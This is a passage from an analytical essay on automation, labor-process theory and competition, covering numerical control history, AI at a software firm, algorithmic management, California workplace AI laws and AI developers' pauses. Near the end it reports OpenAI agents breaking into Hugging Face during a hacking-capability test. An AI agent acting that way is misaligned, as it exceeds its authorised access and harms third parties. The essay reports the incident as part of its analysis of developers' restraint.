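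The effect on total employment is less certain. In October 2022, Boustan and colleagues reported in an earlier version, *Automation After the Assembly Line*, that total employment rose in exposed industries. By June 2024, they estimated a fall of about 6%, which was not statistically significant. They still report higher productivity and fewer production workers in the version that the *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted in 2025, so those results seem more reliable.

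Non-union employment fell by about 15% for the same ten-point difference in exposure, while union employment did not change. Boustan and colleagues could not tell whether unionized firms bought the machines more slowly or agreed to protect jobs, but suspected the latter. When General Motors planned to bring CNC machines into its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in 1984, the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees instead of opposing the machines. Workers' bargaining power thus seems to have affected who bore the job losses, even where it did not affect whether firms adopted the machines.

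Many other workers found jobs elsewhere. Across 722 local labor markets, those more exposed to CNC lost more jobs in metal manufacturing between 1970 and 2000, but total employment hardly changed because other industries grew. CNC had little effect on wood and plastics until much later, so a displaced machinist could move to a factory that still needed people. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a technology that would reach those other industries too.

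### Deskilling without machines

The clearest evidence that skill fell comes from the nineteenth century, and it suggests machines were not the main reason. In the 1890s Congress ordered the Commissioner of Labor to compare hand and machine production. For several hundred products, such as a hundred pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes, his agents recorded each step of production in modern factories and then found out how people had made the same things by older methods.

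Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024), in *De-skilling*, matched 4,398 operations done both by hand and in factories, and classified the workers by job title. On average across these operations, skilled workers accounted for about 44% of the working time by hand and 13% in the factories. Less skilled workers took over at least part of the skilled workers' time in almost 36% of the operations, and in 30% they replaced skilled workers completely.

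Only 55% of the factory operations used mechanical power, almost always steam. The skilled share fell by about 36 percentage points in the powered operations, but also by about 25 points in the unpowered ones. Factory workers using hand tools were therefore much less likely to be craftsmen than people doing the same work in a traditional shop.

Owners presumably installed power where they expected the most profit, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of power on skill. Atack and colleagues therefore based their estimate on which activities could have been mechanized by 1900, because owners had no influence over what was technically feasible. A member of their team who knew the history of technology took a list of the verbs describing the hand operations and, without consulting the government study, separated activities that could have been mechanized by then, such as cutting and sewing,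 from those that could not, such as overseeing and marking.

They found that using power made deskilling about 10 percentage points more likely. Of all operations, 36% lost skill. Since 55% used power, power accounts for about 5.6 of those 36 points, or 16% of the deskilling. The division of labor accounted for substantially more. Each factory worker performed a smaller share of the tasks needed to make the product, as Babbage had recommended.

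These figures have weaknesses. For about three-quarters of the products, the agents had to rely on people's memories of the old methods, in one case from as early as 1813. The agents also looked for the most advanced factories, so the loss of skill was probably smaller in manufacturing as a whole. Job titles are a poor guide to what workers know. The most common title was "machine hand", which Atack and colleagues counted as semi-skilled. If some machine hands were highly skilled, machines contributed less to deskilling than the estimated 16%.

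The results fit Braverman's account fairly well, since he had put the division of work before its mechanization. They count against the view that machines required the loss of skill, because so much of that loss happened in operations that did not use power.

But they don't show that employers divided the work in order to control it. The typical factory production run was about fifteen times as large as a hand shop's, and giving each worker a narrow task makes more sense when there are more goods to make. Better transport had helped create the larger markets for those goods. Factories also needed, on average, only 17% of the time that hand workers took for the same operation. An owner with no interest in authority would still have wanted that saving, and one who refused to divide the work would have had to compete with those who did.

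## Who decides how AI is used at work, and for what purpose?

Counts of factory operations can't show why an owner arranged the work a certain way, and much of the evidence on AI at work also consists of counts. Noble had letters, a diary and interviews, so he could ask who chose a machine, what workable alternative they turned down, what reason they gave, and who gained. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is fairly good on who chooses workplace AI, but there is much less on rejected alternatives and least on motive.

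### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed the engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the unnamed company and their 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

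In this case, an identifiable executive made the decision. Some other companies have gone further. He et al. cite press reports that Shopify called effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase fired engineers who did not adopt the tools.

Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Little of this rise seems to have come directly from the order, since output barely changed when the email went out. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with use.

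The main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The rest of the doubling came from a rise across the whole company, which could reflect the mandate, better models or something else. The 1.46 figure is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and one stricter comparison found no statistically significant effect.

Some developers had started using AI before the email. Of the 564 with enough data to analyze, 113 never used either of the two AI tools the company tracked, although some may have left before the tools became common. The executive chose the target, but developers had some say in how, and perhaps whether, they used AI to reach it.

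### Who checks the code?

The company also changed how it checked code, which the target did not measure. For every 100 pull requests it handled in early 2025, it handled about 310 by April 2026, while the number of developers who reviewed them rose by only half. The share that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total grew, the number that people reviewed still rose from 89 to about 211, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share on which human reviewers left a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

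This could have happened without anybody wanting less human oversight. The developers produced more code than their colleagues could review, so the company sent it through automated review and, late in the period, automatic approval. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to give up close oversight because rivals without it will move faster. Here an executive's target added to the pressure. A labor historian would call the target a choice, but oversight shrank as a side effect of it, which also looks much like drift.

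It is unclear how much harm this did. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though this measure misses many defects. Like tape time at Lynn, the count of merged pull requests was easy for managers to read but left out important work.

It is also hard to say who gained. The company got more code. The maker of Claude Code, one of the two tools, earned much more from the company, whose monthly spending per developer rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues do not report pay or profits, so we can't tell whether developers shared in the benefit or whether the extra code was worth what it cost.

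### Software that supervises

Employers also use software to do part of a manager's job, such as assigning shifts, tracking the pace of work or rating performance. This is called algorithmic management. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

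These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. It covers fifteen uses, including scheduling, and the software need not involve AI. The differences between countries are more informative, especially for tools that evaluate workers:

| Firms using software to | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
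| evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

American firms were more than twice as likely as European ones to evaluate workers with the technology, which would be hard to explain if the technology alone determined how firms managed people. The OECD suggests that regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and talks between employers and employees may all play a part. Sorge and colleagues, and Kelley, described much the same influences for machine tools.

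The OECD also reports that cost was the most common reason some firms had not adopted the tools. In every country except the United States, the next most common reason was resistance from staff, followed by concern for workers. So workers' objections seem to stop some managers. But the OECD's brief doesn't report why other firms did adopt the tools, and Noble's argument depends on their reasons.

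About 60% of managers who used the software said it had improved their decisions, which the OECD attributes to more information, greater speed and more autonomy for managers. Yet 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% could not follow the software's logic. The labor-process reply attributes decisions to identifiable people, but in some firms even the managers have trouble identifying them.

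Some evidence suggests that firms could design these systems differently. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, describes a laboratory experiment in which workers, managers and members of works councils (elected bodies that represent a firm's employees) discussed a new technology. These discussions could produce a design that participants thought would keep the productivity gains and improve workers' jobs. This is better evidence than a designer's promise, because managers took part in the agreement. But it rests on the participants' judgment rather than on results in a working business, and record-playback had also looked promising before anyone tried it in ordinary machine shops. Milanez calls for trials with more people, industries and countries.

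An older precedent comes from Scandinavia. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* reports that trade unions there took part in projects to design workplace computer systems during the 1970s and 1980s, and that the projects' aims included workplace democracy and workers' skills.

Consulting workers may not give them much influence, however. Managers at almost two-thirds of firms in the OECD survey said their firm had consulted workers or their representatives about the software. In a policy study by FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, fewer than half of workers in Finland were satisfied with what their employer told them or felt they could influence decisions about algorithms. The OECD did not survey Finland. According to a Norwegian survey in the FEPS study, algorithmic management was linked to less autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress, but these effects were not inevitable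 and depended on conditions at the workplace.

### Which tasks would workers hand over?

Workers want some of their own tasks automated. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations how much they would want an AI system to do tasks from their jobs if it could do them completely. Even after workers considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether they might lose their job, their average answer was above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. The most common reason, which workers gave in about 69% of favorable responses, was that automation would free their time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above the midpoint. One worker in that field wanted help with tedious workflow but "no content creation".

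Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well current systems could do each task. Their ratings correlated only weakly with what workers wanted (0.17, where 1 would mean the two ranked the tasks in the same order and 0 would mean no relation).

Shao and colleagues then used a language model to match descriptions of companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to work tasks. Of these matches, 41.0% were with tasks that workers had little desire to automate, which they called a critical mismatch. That may be too strong, because the average number of start-ups per task did not differ significantly between tasks that workers wanted to hand over and tasks they did not. The start-ups seem to have ignored workers' wishes rather than deliberately opposed them.

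An employer also still has to buy a start-up's product. Shao and colleagues did not compare workers' wishes with what employers had installed. Their data come from the first five months of 2025, so the experts' ratings are probably more out of date than the workers' preferences.

The workers and experts also rated how much human involvement each task needed, from none to continuous. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, and workers wanted less involvement in the remaining quarter or so. Where they disagree, employers will usually decide. An expert's rating that a task is suitable for AI alone does not show that a firm must take people out of it. Keeping them involved may cost more, but it is a workable alternative in the sense that matters for the labor-process reply.

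### Workers who adopt AI unasked

An office worker can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, whereas a machinist could not bring his own numerically controlled mill to work. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez et al., 2025) reports that about a third of workers in the European Union used AI for work in 2024 and 2025, but that figure alone doesn't show how many did so on their own initiative. The software developers who took up AI before their company required it are a clearer case. They were already far more productive than their colleagues, so it seems unlikely that a manager had forced them to use it to catch up.

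Tools that employees adopt on their own are a difficulty for the labor-process reply. If many employees start using a tool because it makes their own jobs easier, no manager has to choose it. Once enough of them use it, their output may become the standard that everyone else has to meet. The drift account describes this kind of process.

One possible answer is that workers consent to their employer's purposes, as Burawoy's piece-rate workers did when they made a game of beating their quotas. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* urges researchers to study this kind of consent in workplaces that use computers. The idea is useful, but if forced use of AI counts as coercion and voluntary use counts as consent to exploitation, no pattern of use could count against the theory. It would be fairer to ask whether workers who save time go home earlier or earn more, or whether their employer raises the target.

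AI may also help less experienced workers, which seems to be the opposite of what Braverman feared. He et al. cite research that found larger gains for these workers in writing and customer support. They also cite coding research that suggests experienced developers gain more, because they are better at checking what AI produces. In their own data, the gain did not differ significantly between junior and senior engineers.

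Managers' output of pull requests rose the most, by about 86%, when they adopted AI, probably because many had written little code before. Braverman described managers taking planning away from the people who did the work. At this company, some managers were also doing more of the work themselves.

A gain for novices can still weaken the position of experienced workers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experienced support agent earns $30 an hour and answers ten customers an hour, while a novice earns $20 and answers six. The experienced agent costs $3 per customer and the novice about $3.33. With an AI assistant, the experienced agent answers eleven and the novice ten, so the costs fall to about $2.73 and $2. The experienced agent is still more productive, but the employer now saves money by hiring novices. This makes the experienced agent easier to replace, even if the employer wasn't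 seeking control. The employer gets the saving Babbage described without dividing the job.

### When software does the planning

Some labor-process writers think AI changes the position of managers as well as workers. Mikamoto (2026), in *Real Subsumption and AI*, uses Marx's term "real subsumption", which describes employers remaking the work itself and taking over the knowledge it requires, rather than only dictating hours and output. Mikamoto reads Braverman as saying that managers who followed Taylor did this for the owners, often against resistance. Mikamoto argues that AI can now collect much of that knowledge as data, so owners no longer need managers between them and the workers.

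Mikamoto gives two main examples from Japan. Nichirei Foods, the country's largest frozen-food company, introduced a Hitachi system that uses past production plans to decide where to place workers, which experts had previously done from experience. At the brewer Kirin, training a professional brewer took ten years or more. The company interviewed skilled workers at each factory and helped develop an AI system that incorporated their know-how. Managers now use AI and past production records to set the combination of ingredients and fermentation times.

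Kirin's system, like record-playback, starts from what a skilled person does. The decisions still went to managers, which supports Noble's caution about record-playback.

The examples support part of Mikamoto's argument. Both companies reduced their dependence on experts, including some who planned other people's work. But managers still used the systems, so the examples do not show that owners could do without managers. Mikamoto also relies on a company announcement from 2020 and a press report from 2017, which are weak evidence of how the systems worked in daily use. Buyers of numerical control had also expected to manage with unskilled operators. A firm that needs a decade to train a brewer has an obvious reason to record what its brewers know, whether or not it wants more control over them.

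Nichirei is not typical of Japan either, where only a quarter of managers in the OECD survey said their firms used software to instruct workers. If systems like Nichirei's do spread, anyone making the labor-process reply will have fewer managers to point to. People would still choose and own the systems, but fewer people inside a firm would be in a position to decide differently.

*Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI*, published in Monthly Review, the socialist magazine that Sweezy edited, puts more weight on workers. It draws on Marx's idea of the "collective worker", which includes everyone whose labor goes into a product and the knowledge transferred from them to machines. Marx noticed that Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system, described the automatic factory in two ways. In one, workers skillfully tend a system of machines. In the other, the factory is a huge machine, and the workers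 are parts that obey it. Marx thought the first could apply to any large-scale use of machinery, while the second described how capitalists used it.

On this reading, a factory controls its workers because of how owners have organized production, and workers could organize it differently. This labor-process reply explains why people might mistake a social arrangement for a fact about machines, but it does not settle whether AI systems could someday do the work with hardly any workers.

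### What California changed

On September 30, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four laws on AI and surveillance at work. From July 1, 2027, one of them, Senate Bill 947, bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely on one "primarily", a person has to corroborate the decision, using the data behind it or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output, the employer may not use it. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily". CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone, which is broader than what the law says.

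Suppose software ranks two hundred warehouse workers and a manager wants to dismiss the bottom five. If the ranking is the main reason, someone has to check each case. If the manager says it was one consideration among several, the employer may argue that this duty does not apply. Where the duty does apply, its effect will depend largely on how carefully people check. At the software company, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment. California requires more than that, because a reviewer has to find evidence that supports the decision, but a hurried reviewer could still do little more than agree with the software.

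The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the law, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the earlier bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, protected independent contractors, and in most cases required employers to tell workers before using a system.

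So the unions won a limit on how employers use these systems to punish people, but not a say in which systems employers buy. Norway's law on new technology went further by requiring companies to work with the union. Another California law comes closer to regulating purchases, since it bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions or collect data on their nervous systems, with an exception for safety.

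### Looking for the reason

From January 1, 2027, a further law, Senate Bill 951, will add to what employers must report in the notices they already give of mass layoffs, relocations and closures. When AI or other automation is wholly or substantially the cause, the notice must include the number of workers affected, their occupations, the functions being automated, and the type of technology. The state will publish summaries, so researchers will be able to see who lost their jobs to which kind of system, at least where employers admit that automation was the cause. The notices won't show what else the employer considered, or why it chose as it did.

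Noble's best documents contained reasons, such as Leifer's complaint that Specialmatic left too many decisions to the shop floor. The chief technology officer's email is not comparable evidence, because it gave a large group of employees a goal, a deadline and a measure, and an executive writing to employees has good reason to stress productivity whatever else he or she wants. The equivalent of Leifer's assessment would be an internal document in which a manager compared two AI systems of similar cost and rejected one because it left too much to the staff. None of the studies of AI at work described so far draws on such a document. Its absence is only weak evidence against a control motive, since Noble gathered much of his material decades after the events.

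Even people who sympathize with workers often say employers automate to cut costs. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), Sen. Jerry McNerney's office said that employers were using AI to raise productivity and save money, although McNerney had written Senate Bill 947 to restrain them. Sweezy wrote in a 1957 anonymous study for a Wall Street investment house, quoted in Monthly Review, that "the purpose of automation is to cut costs."

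Labor-process writers need not disagree, since *Labor, Capital, and Machine* attributes to Friedman and Edwards the view that employers seek control for the sake of profit. The two motives can be told apart only where control and profit conflict, as Noble believed they did at Lynn.

The paper also advises researchers to "study up", that is, to study managers as well as the workers who use a system. For AI, companies would have to open more of their files than they may want to. The software company gave He and colleagues its code history and records of who used AI. These show in detail what developers did after June 2025, but not what the executives had discussed before the email went out.

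## Did competition leave the decision-makers a choice?

Even if the software company opened its files, they might only show executives agreeing that they had to double output because their competitors would. Competitive pressure is a serious objection to the labor-process reply. On this view, managers did choose the machines, and perhaps liked the control, but rivals would have driven out any manager who chose differently. If so, we can name the people who carried out the change without explaining why it happened.

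Even an executive who wants to do something anyway has good reason to claim that competition left no alternative. We can check this claim by looking at what happened to firms that chose differently and by asking who set the terms of competition.

### Marx on the individual capitalist

Labor-process writers can't dismiss the argument that competition left employers no choice as an economist's excuse, because Marx made a version of it. In *Capital Volume One*, he described employers who overworked people, including children, until their health failed. He attributed this to free competition, which confronted each capitalist with "external coercive laws", rather than to the individual capitalist's ill will. An employer who shortened the working day would have higher costs than competitors who didn't, and would lose business to them.

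In 1863, for example, twenty-six pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law. They said they deplored the evils of the trade but could not prevent them by any agreement among themselves. Manufacturers in Blackburn did agree to shorten the hours in all their mills after the price of cotton rose, for a period that ended in November 1871. The wealthier firms took advantage of the drop in production to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised to help pay for the campaign.

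Workers were in a similar position. When the factory inspector Leonard Horner and his staff questioned workers in Lancashire in 1848, about 70% favored a ten-hour day. Most of the men working twelve to fifteen hours said they would rather work ten for less pay, but that somebody else would take their place if they refused the longer hours.

Marx did not accept every claim of necessity, however. The Sandersons, who made steel, ran their works day and night. They said that without night work their machinery would stand idle half the time, and they would have to double their premises to produce as much. Marx replied that other manufacturers worked only by day and bore the same loss. E. F. Sanderson then pointed to the fuel and time that his furnaces would waste if they cooled overnight. He may have been right about this waste, but he did not show that it would have made the firm fail.

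The English cotton industry is a better test because Parliament did eventually limit its hours. In 1855 an inspector reported that Prussian factory hands worked at least ten hours a week more than their English competitors. Yet Marx called 1860 an unparalleled year for the English cotton trade. This shows that English mills could survive competition from foreign mills with longer hours. It doesn't show that the law cost them nothing, because they may have had other advantages that made up for the shorter day.

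Marx's claim was therefore about what one capitalist could do alone. He thought that capital would disregard workers' health "unless under compulsion from society", and that such compulsion was possible. Competition explains why Wedgwood did not act without a law, but not why Parliament took so long to pass an effective one. Between 1802 and 1833, Parliament passed five labor laws but provided no money to enforce them.

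### Selection among technologies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later worked with Zwetsloot on structural risk, gave a more general version in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He thought critics mostly used the term "technological determinism" to dismiss claims that deserved a hearing. To support some of those claims, he proposed a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism, in which economic and military competition keeps societies and their technologies on fairly predictable paths.

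The mechanism resembles natural selection. Firms or states try different technologies, for whatever reasons, and some make their users richer or stronger. Rivals then adopt the same technologies, lose ground, or disappear. Eventually most of the survivors use the advantageous technology, even if none of them wanted a world in which everyone had to use it.

Christopher Bertram had made a related Marxist argument in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*. He argued that a higher level of technological development makes a state or culture more likely to survive economic and military conflict. Some backward states still survive for a long time, perhaps because nobody is interested in attacking them.

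Dafoe did not expect this to hold everywhere. He thought determinists and their critics could both be right depending on the conditions, most prominently the scale of analysis. A historian who follows one factory for ten years will see people arguing about machines and choosing between them, while one who compares many countries over two centuries will see nearly all of them adopting steam power and electricity. Noble worked mostly at the smaller scale, so his findings could be correct without refuting Dafoe.

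The mechanism also works only if competition is strong enough to hurt firms that choose wrongly, and if the technology gives its users an advantage. A firm with a comfortable lead can stick with a costly choice for years. If two machines are about equally profitable, competition doesn't favor either, and managers are free to pick the one that gives them more control. The labor-process reply is strongest in this case, and Noble claimed that record-playback was such an alternative.

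### Who made numerical control pay?

Noble's ninth chapter, on the spread of numerical control, shows that the pressure to buy came from the Air Force. The Air Force paid for much of the development, created a market for the machines, and covered defense contractors' costs for training, maintenance, computing and programming. It also made modern equipment a condition of staying in the defense business.

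Large contractors passed this condition on to their suppliers. Wilfred Garvin of the Small Business Administration noted in 1971 that aerospace firms were sending small suppliers punched cards instead of drawings. Shops that could not use the cards were unable to bid. Senator David Gambrell, who chaired a subcommittee on the subject, thought these demands were probably the biggest motive for buying NC that the subcommittee had found.

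A large buyer can create the competitive pressure to adopt numerical control (NC). Suppose, with invented numbers, that NC returns 2 to a firm and conventional tools return 3. A firm that cares only about money keeps its conventional tools. If the buyer adds a subsidy of 2 to NC, NC returns 4 and the firm earns more by switching. If it doesn't switch, rivals that do will earn 1 more than it does, which they can use to cut prices or buy more equipment. The firm's manager can then truthfully say that competition required NC. But the buyer's subsidy made NC more profitable than conventional tools, and the buyer could reverse that by withdrawing it.

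A buyer can get the same result without a subsidy by refusing to order from firms that use conventional tools. If losing those orders reduces the return on conventional tools from 3 to 1, NC wins with its original return of 2. NC can also win without a buyer's help if someone builds an NC machine cheap enough to raise NC's return to, say, 3.5.

| | NC returns | Conventional tools return | A profit-seeking firm buys |
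|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2 | 3 | conventional tools |
| Buyer subsidizes NC | 4 | 3 | NC |
| Buyer orders only from NC users | 2 | 1 | NC |
| Cheaper NC machine | 3.5 | 3 | NC |

The firm behaves the same way in the last three rows, so we can't tell from its behavior whether the pressure came from a better machine or from a powerful customer. Noble provides evidence on this, because most metalworking shops did not have the Air Force's support. In 1971, 95% of the smaller firms in the industry owned no NC machines. If competition had already made NC necessary for survival, most of these firms should have been failing.

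Lack of credit doesn't seem to explain the figure. From 1966 the Small Business Administration offered loans for up to 85% of the price of an NC machine, with only the machine as security. It made sixty-six loans in three years and ended the program in 1970 for lack of use. Adopting NC also put some firms at a competitive disadvantage. Some shops that had bought early, after salesmen promised large savings, had trouble keeping the machines busy, and a few went bankrupt.

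Many managers nevertheless felt that they had to buy. Their fear was real, but people who stood to gain had encouraged it. The editor of the trade magazine *Tooling and Production* warned them that NC would do as much for their competitors as for them. Harry Ankeney of Giddings and Lewis, which sold the machines, told readers to "get in fast".

The firms that adopted NC most heavily may have faced less competition over costs than others. A. S. Thomas, who sold a programming system called NUFORM, told a Senate committee in 1971 that defense contractors' profits were generally a percentage of their costs, so they had no incentive to economize. Thomas had a commercial interest in the matter, because he had lost contracts despite lower bids when the Defense Department required contractors to use MIT's language APT. But a 1974 study for the Army gave his complaint about APT some independent support.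 It found that NUFORM was the easiest language to learn, and that programming the same parts with it took a third to a half of the time.

The Comptroller General, who audits federal spending, said in a 1976 report that a common language helped many separate firms exploit a new technology. This is a reasonable defense of having a single standard, but not of choosing one that needed large computers. Either way, a buyer specified APT and would not accept a cheaper bid from someone who used another language, so the choice was not the result of price competition.

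### What the wider market chose

Competition did matter over a longer period and a larger area, as Dafoe would expect. German manufacturers could not get American military contracts and, according to one of their engineers, had no interest in a program that needed a big computer. They developed simpler ways to program cheaper machines. In 1973 the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc made more NC machines for commercial customers than all American builders combined. American imports of machine tools rose by 300% between 1960 and 1975. By 1978 the United States was a net importer, with a third of its imports coming from Japan and a fifth from West Germany.

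Noble blames military orders for keeping American builders away from commercial customers. Wages, exchange rates and foreign governments' policies could also have affected trade, so the Air Force may not deserve all the blame. But the success of the cheaper Japanese controls fits his explanation.

American builders could have served these customers earlier. In 1965 the control manufacturer Bendix, whose military designs had cost too much to succeed, set up a separate commercial program under Caruthers, the designer of Specialmatic. The program produced Dynapoint, a simple two-axis control that let the operator override every machine function. It sold well. An operator-friendly machine could therefore make money once a company designed it for ordinary shops, although Dynapoint was still numerically controlled.

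James Childs, president of the Numerical Control Society, warned the Senate that the small shop might become extinct. He pointed out that a large shop could replace thirty-three lathes with five or six NC lathes and a computer, and become as quick and flexible as a small one. But by 1983, according to the inventory Fallows cited, the smallest establishments were increasing their share of NC machines. They had waited for cheaper equipment that suited them, and had stayed in business.

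Noble's evidence fits Dafoe's theory fairly well. Worldwide competition seems to have favored some kind of numerical control, which a machine shop would have found hard to ignore by the 1980s. But competition did not favor the Air Force's kind, and, as Kelley found, it allowed different choices about who should write the programs.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union probably gave the Air Force little choice about wanting fast aircraft. But Noble's comparison with Soviet fighters suggests there was more than one way to build them, and it is hard to see how the rivalry required the Defense Department to insist on APT. The early spread of NC would mostly fail Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk, because the outcome would probably have changed a great deal if this one buyer had behaved differently.

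### AI developers and the cost of waiting

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also say competition limits them. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

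This is close to what Marx would have predicted, because Anthropic made its restraint depend on its rivals. But it is evidence only of how much Anthropic thought a pause would hurt the company, which abandoned the promise before anyone could see whether keeping it would have been ruinous.

That July, employees at the leading companies circulated a letter saying that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately. The AI Daily Brief counted over 1,100 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at its rival OpenAI. The Staffordshire potters had said something similar, and like them, some of the signatories ran the firms they wanted somebody to restrain.

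In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, since the other two needed other people's cooperation. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers take more time without "sacrificing commercial advantage".

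Others agreed quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This suggests that many of them would have preferred to slow down if the others did too. Yet a developer can endorse a slower pace without acting on it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Elon Musk, who leads xAI, backed Amodei without naming any policy, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

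OpenAI had already slowed down on its own. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that the company had also shelved a new model (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

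So OpenAI had some room to choose. It did not wait for a treaty or for Anthropic to stop first, and it stayed in business after the August pause. But the pause lasted only two weeks, and OpenAI was responding to an incident that had damaged another company. Not pausing might have cost it more in lawsuits or lost customers. Shelving the release was potentially a larger sacrifice, though a company may also lose money by selling a model that does things its customers haven't authorized.

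Anthropic's delay in November is easier to interpret as a choice, because it was not a response to an accident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than a hundred other employees. It was continuing smaller research projects, which would make up for some of the lost time.

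A six-week delay matters much more to some developers than to others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer is thirteen weeks ahead of its nearest rival and another is two weeks ahead. If the rivals keep working at the same speed, the delay leaves the first developer seven weeks ahead and the second four weeks behind. If a rival delays for just as long, the gap doesn't change. Anthropic may have found it easier to wait because OpenAI had recently held back a model of its own.

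Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing eleven days before it announced the delay. New shareholders might object to slower growth, but a company with that much cash is unlikely to fail because it starts training a model in January. The delay is therefore good evidence that a rich developer near the front can afford to wait six weeks, but it is little help in judging whether a poorer one could, or whether Anthropic could afford to wait a year.

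### Is restraint always a sacrifice?

Amodei (2026) also argues, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that competition can reward caution, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Many people who accept jobs at Anthropic do so because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. Skilled machinists at Lynn had bargaining power because General Electric needed them, and AI researchers seem to have some for the same reason.

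The mechanism is plausible, but Amodei is describing his own company's success. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that a company that races to build more capable systems to lead on safety pushes others to race too. Amodei concedes part of this, saying that being ahead accelerates the field.

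If caution attracts staff and customers, a cautious company gives up less than it appears to, so a pause is weaker evidence that it resisted competitive pressure. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Such sacrifices would be better evidence, but outsiders would need the company's own forecasts to judge how much it expected to lose.

Competition also isn't Amodei's only reason to keep going. He calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason is about rivals, so he would still have two reasons to continue if every rival agreed to stop. thezvi would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everybody. Amodei's answer would help separate what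 competition makes him do from what he thinks is right, much as the supervisors at Torrin revealed a policy when they had no technical reasons left.

Even the commitment to outside evaluators has proved hard to keep in full. thezvi reports that the companies have given evaluators some access, but less than employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. Secrets are valuable mainly because rivals don't have them, so competition probably limits this kind of openness, though it has not prevented it altogether.

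### Who could change the incentives?

The Air Force, as a customer, had a hold over the development of NC. No single customer seems to have the same hold over AI developers, but governments set some of the terms on which they compete. Antitrust law, for example, forbids many agreements between competitors. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might prevent a coordinated pause of the kind Anthropic had suggested, and Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging". If they are right, part of the pressure on developers comes from a law that officials could clarify or change.

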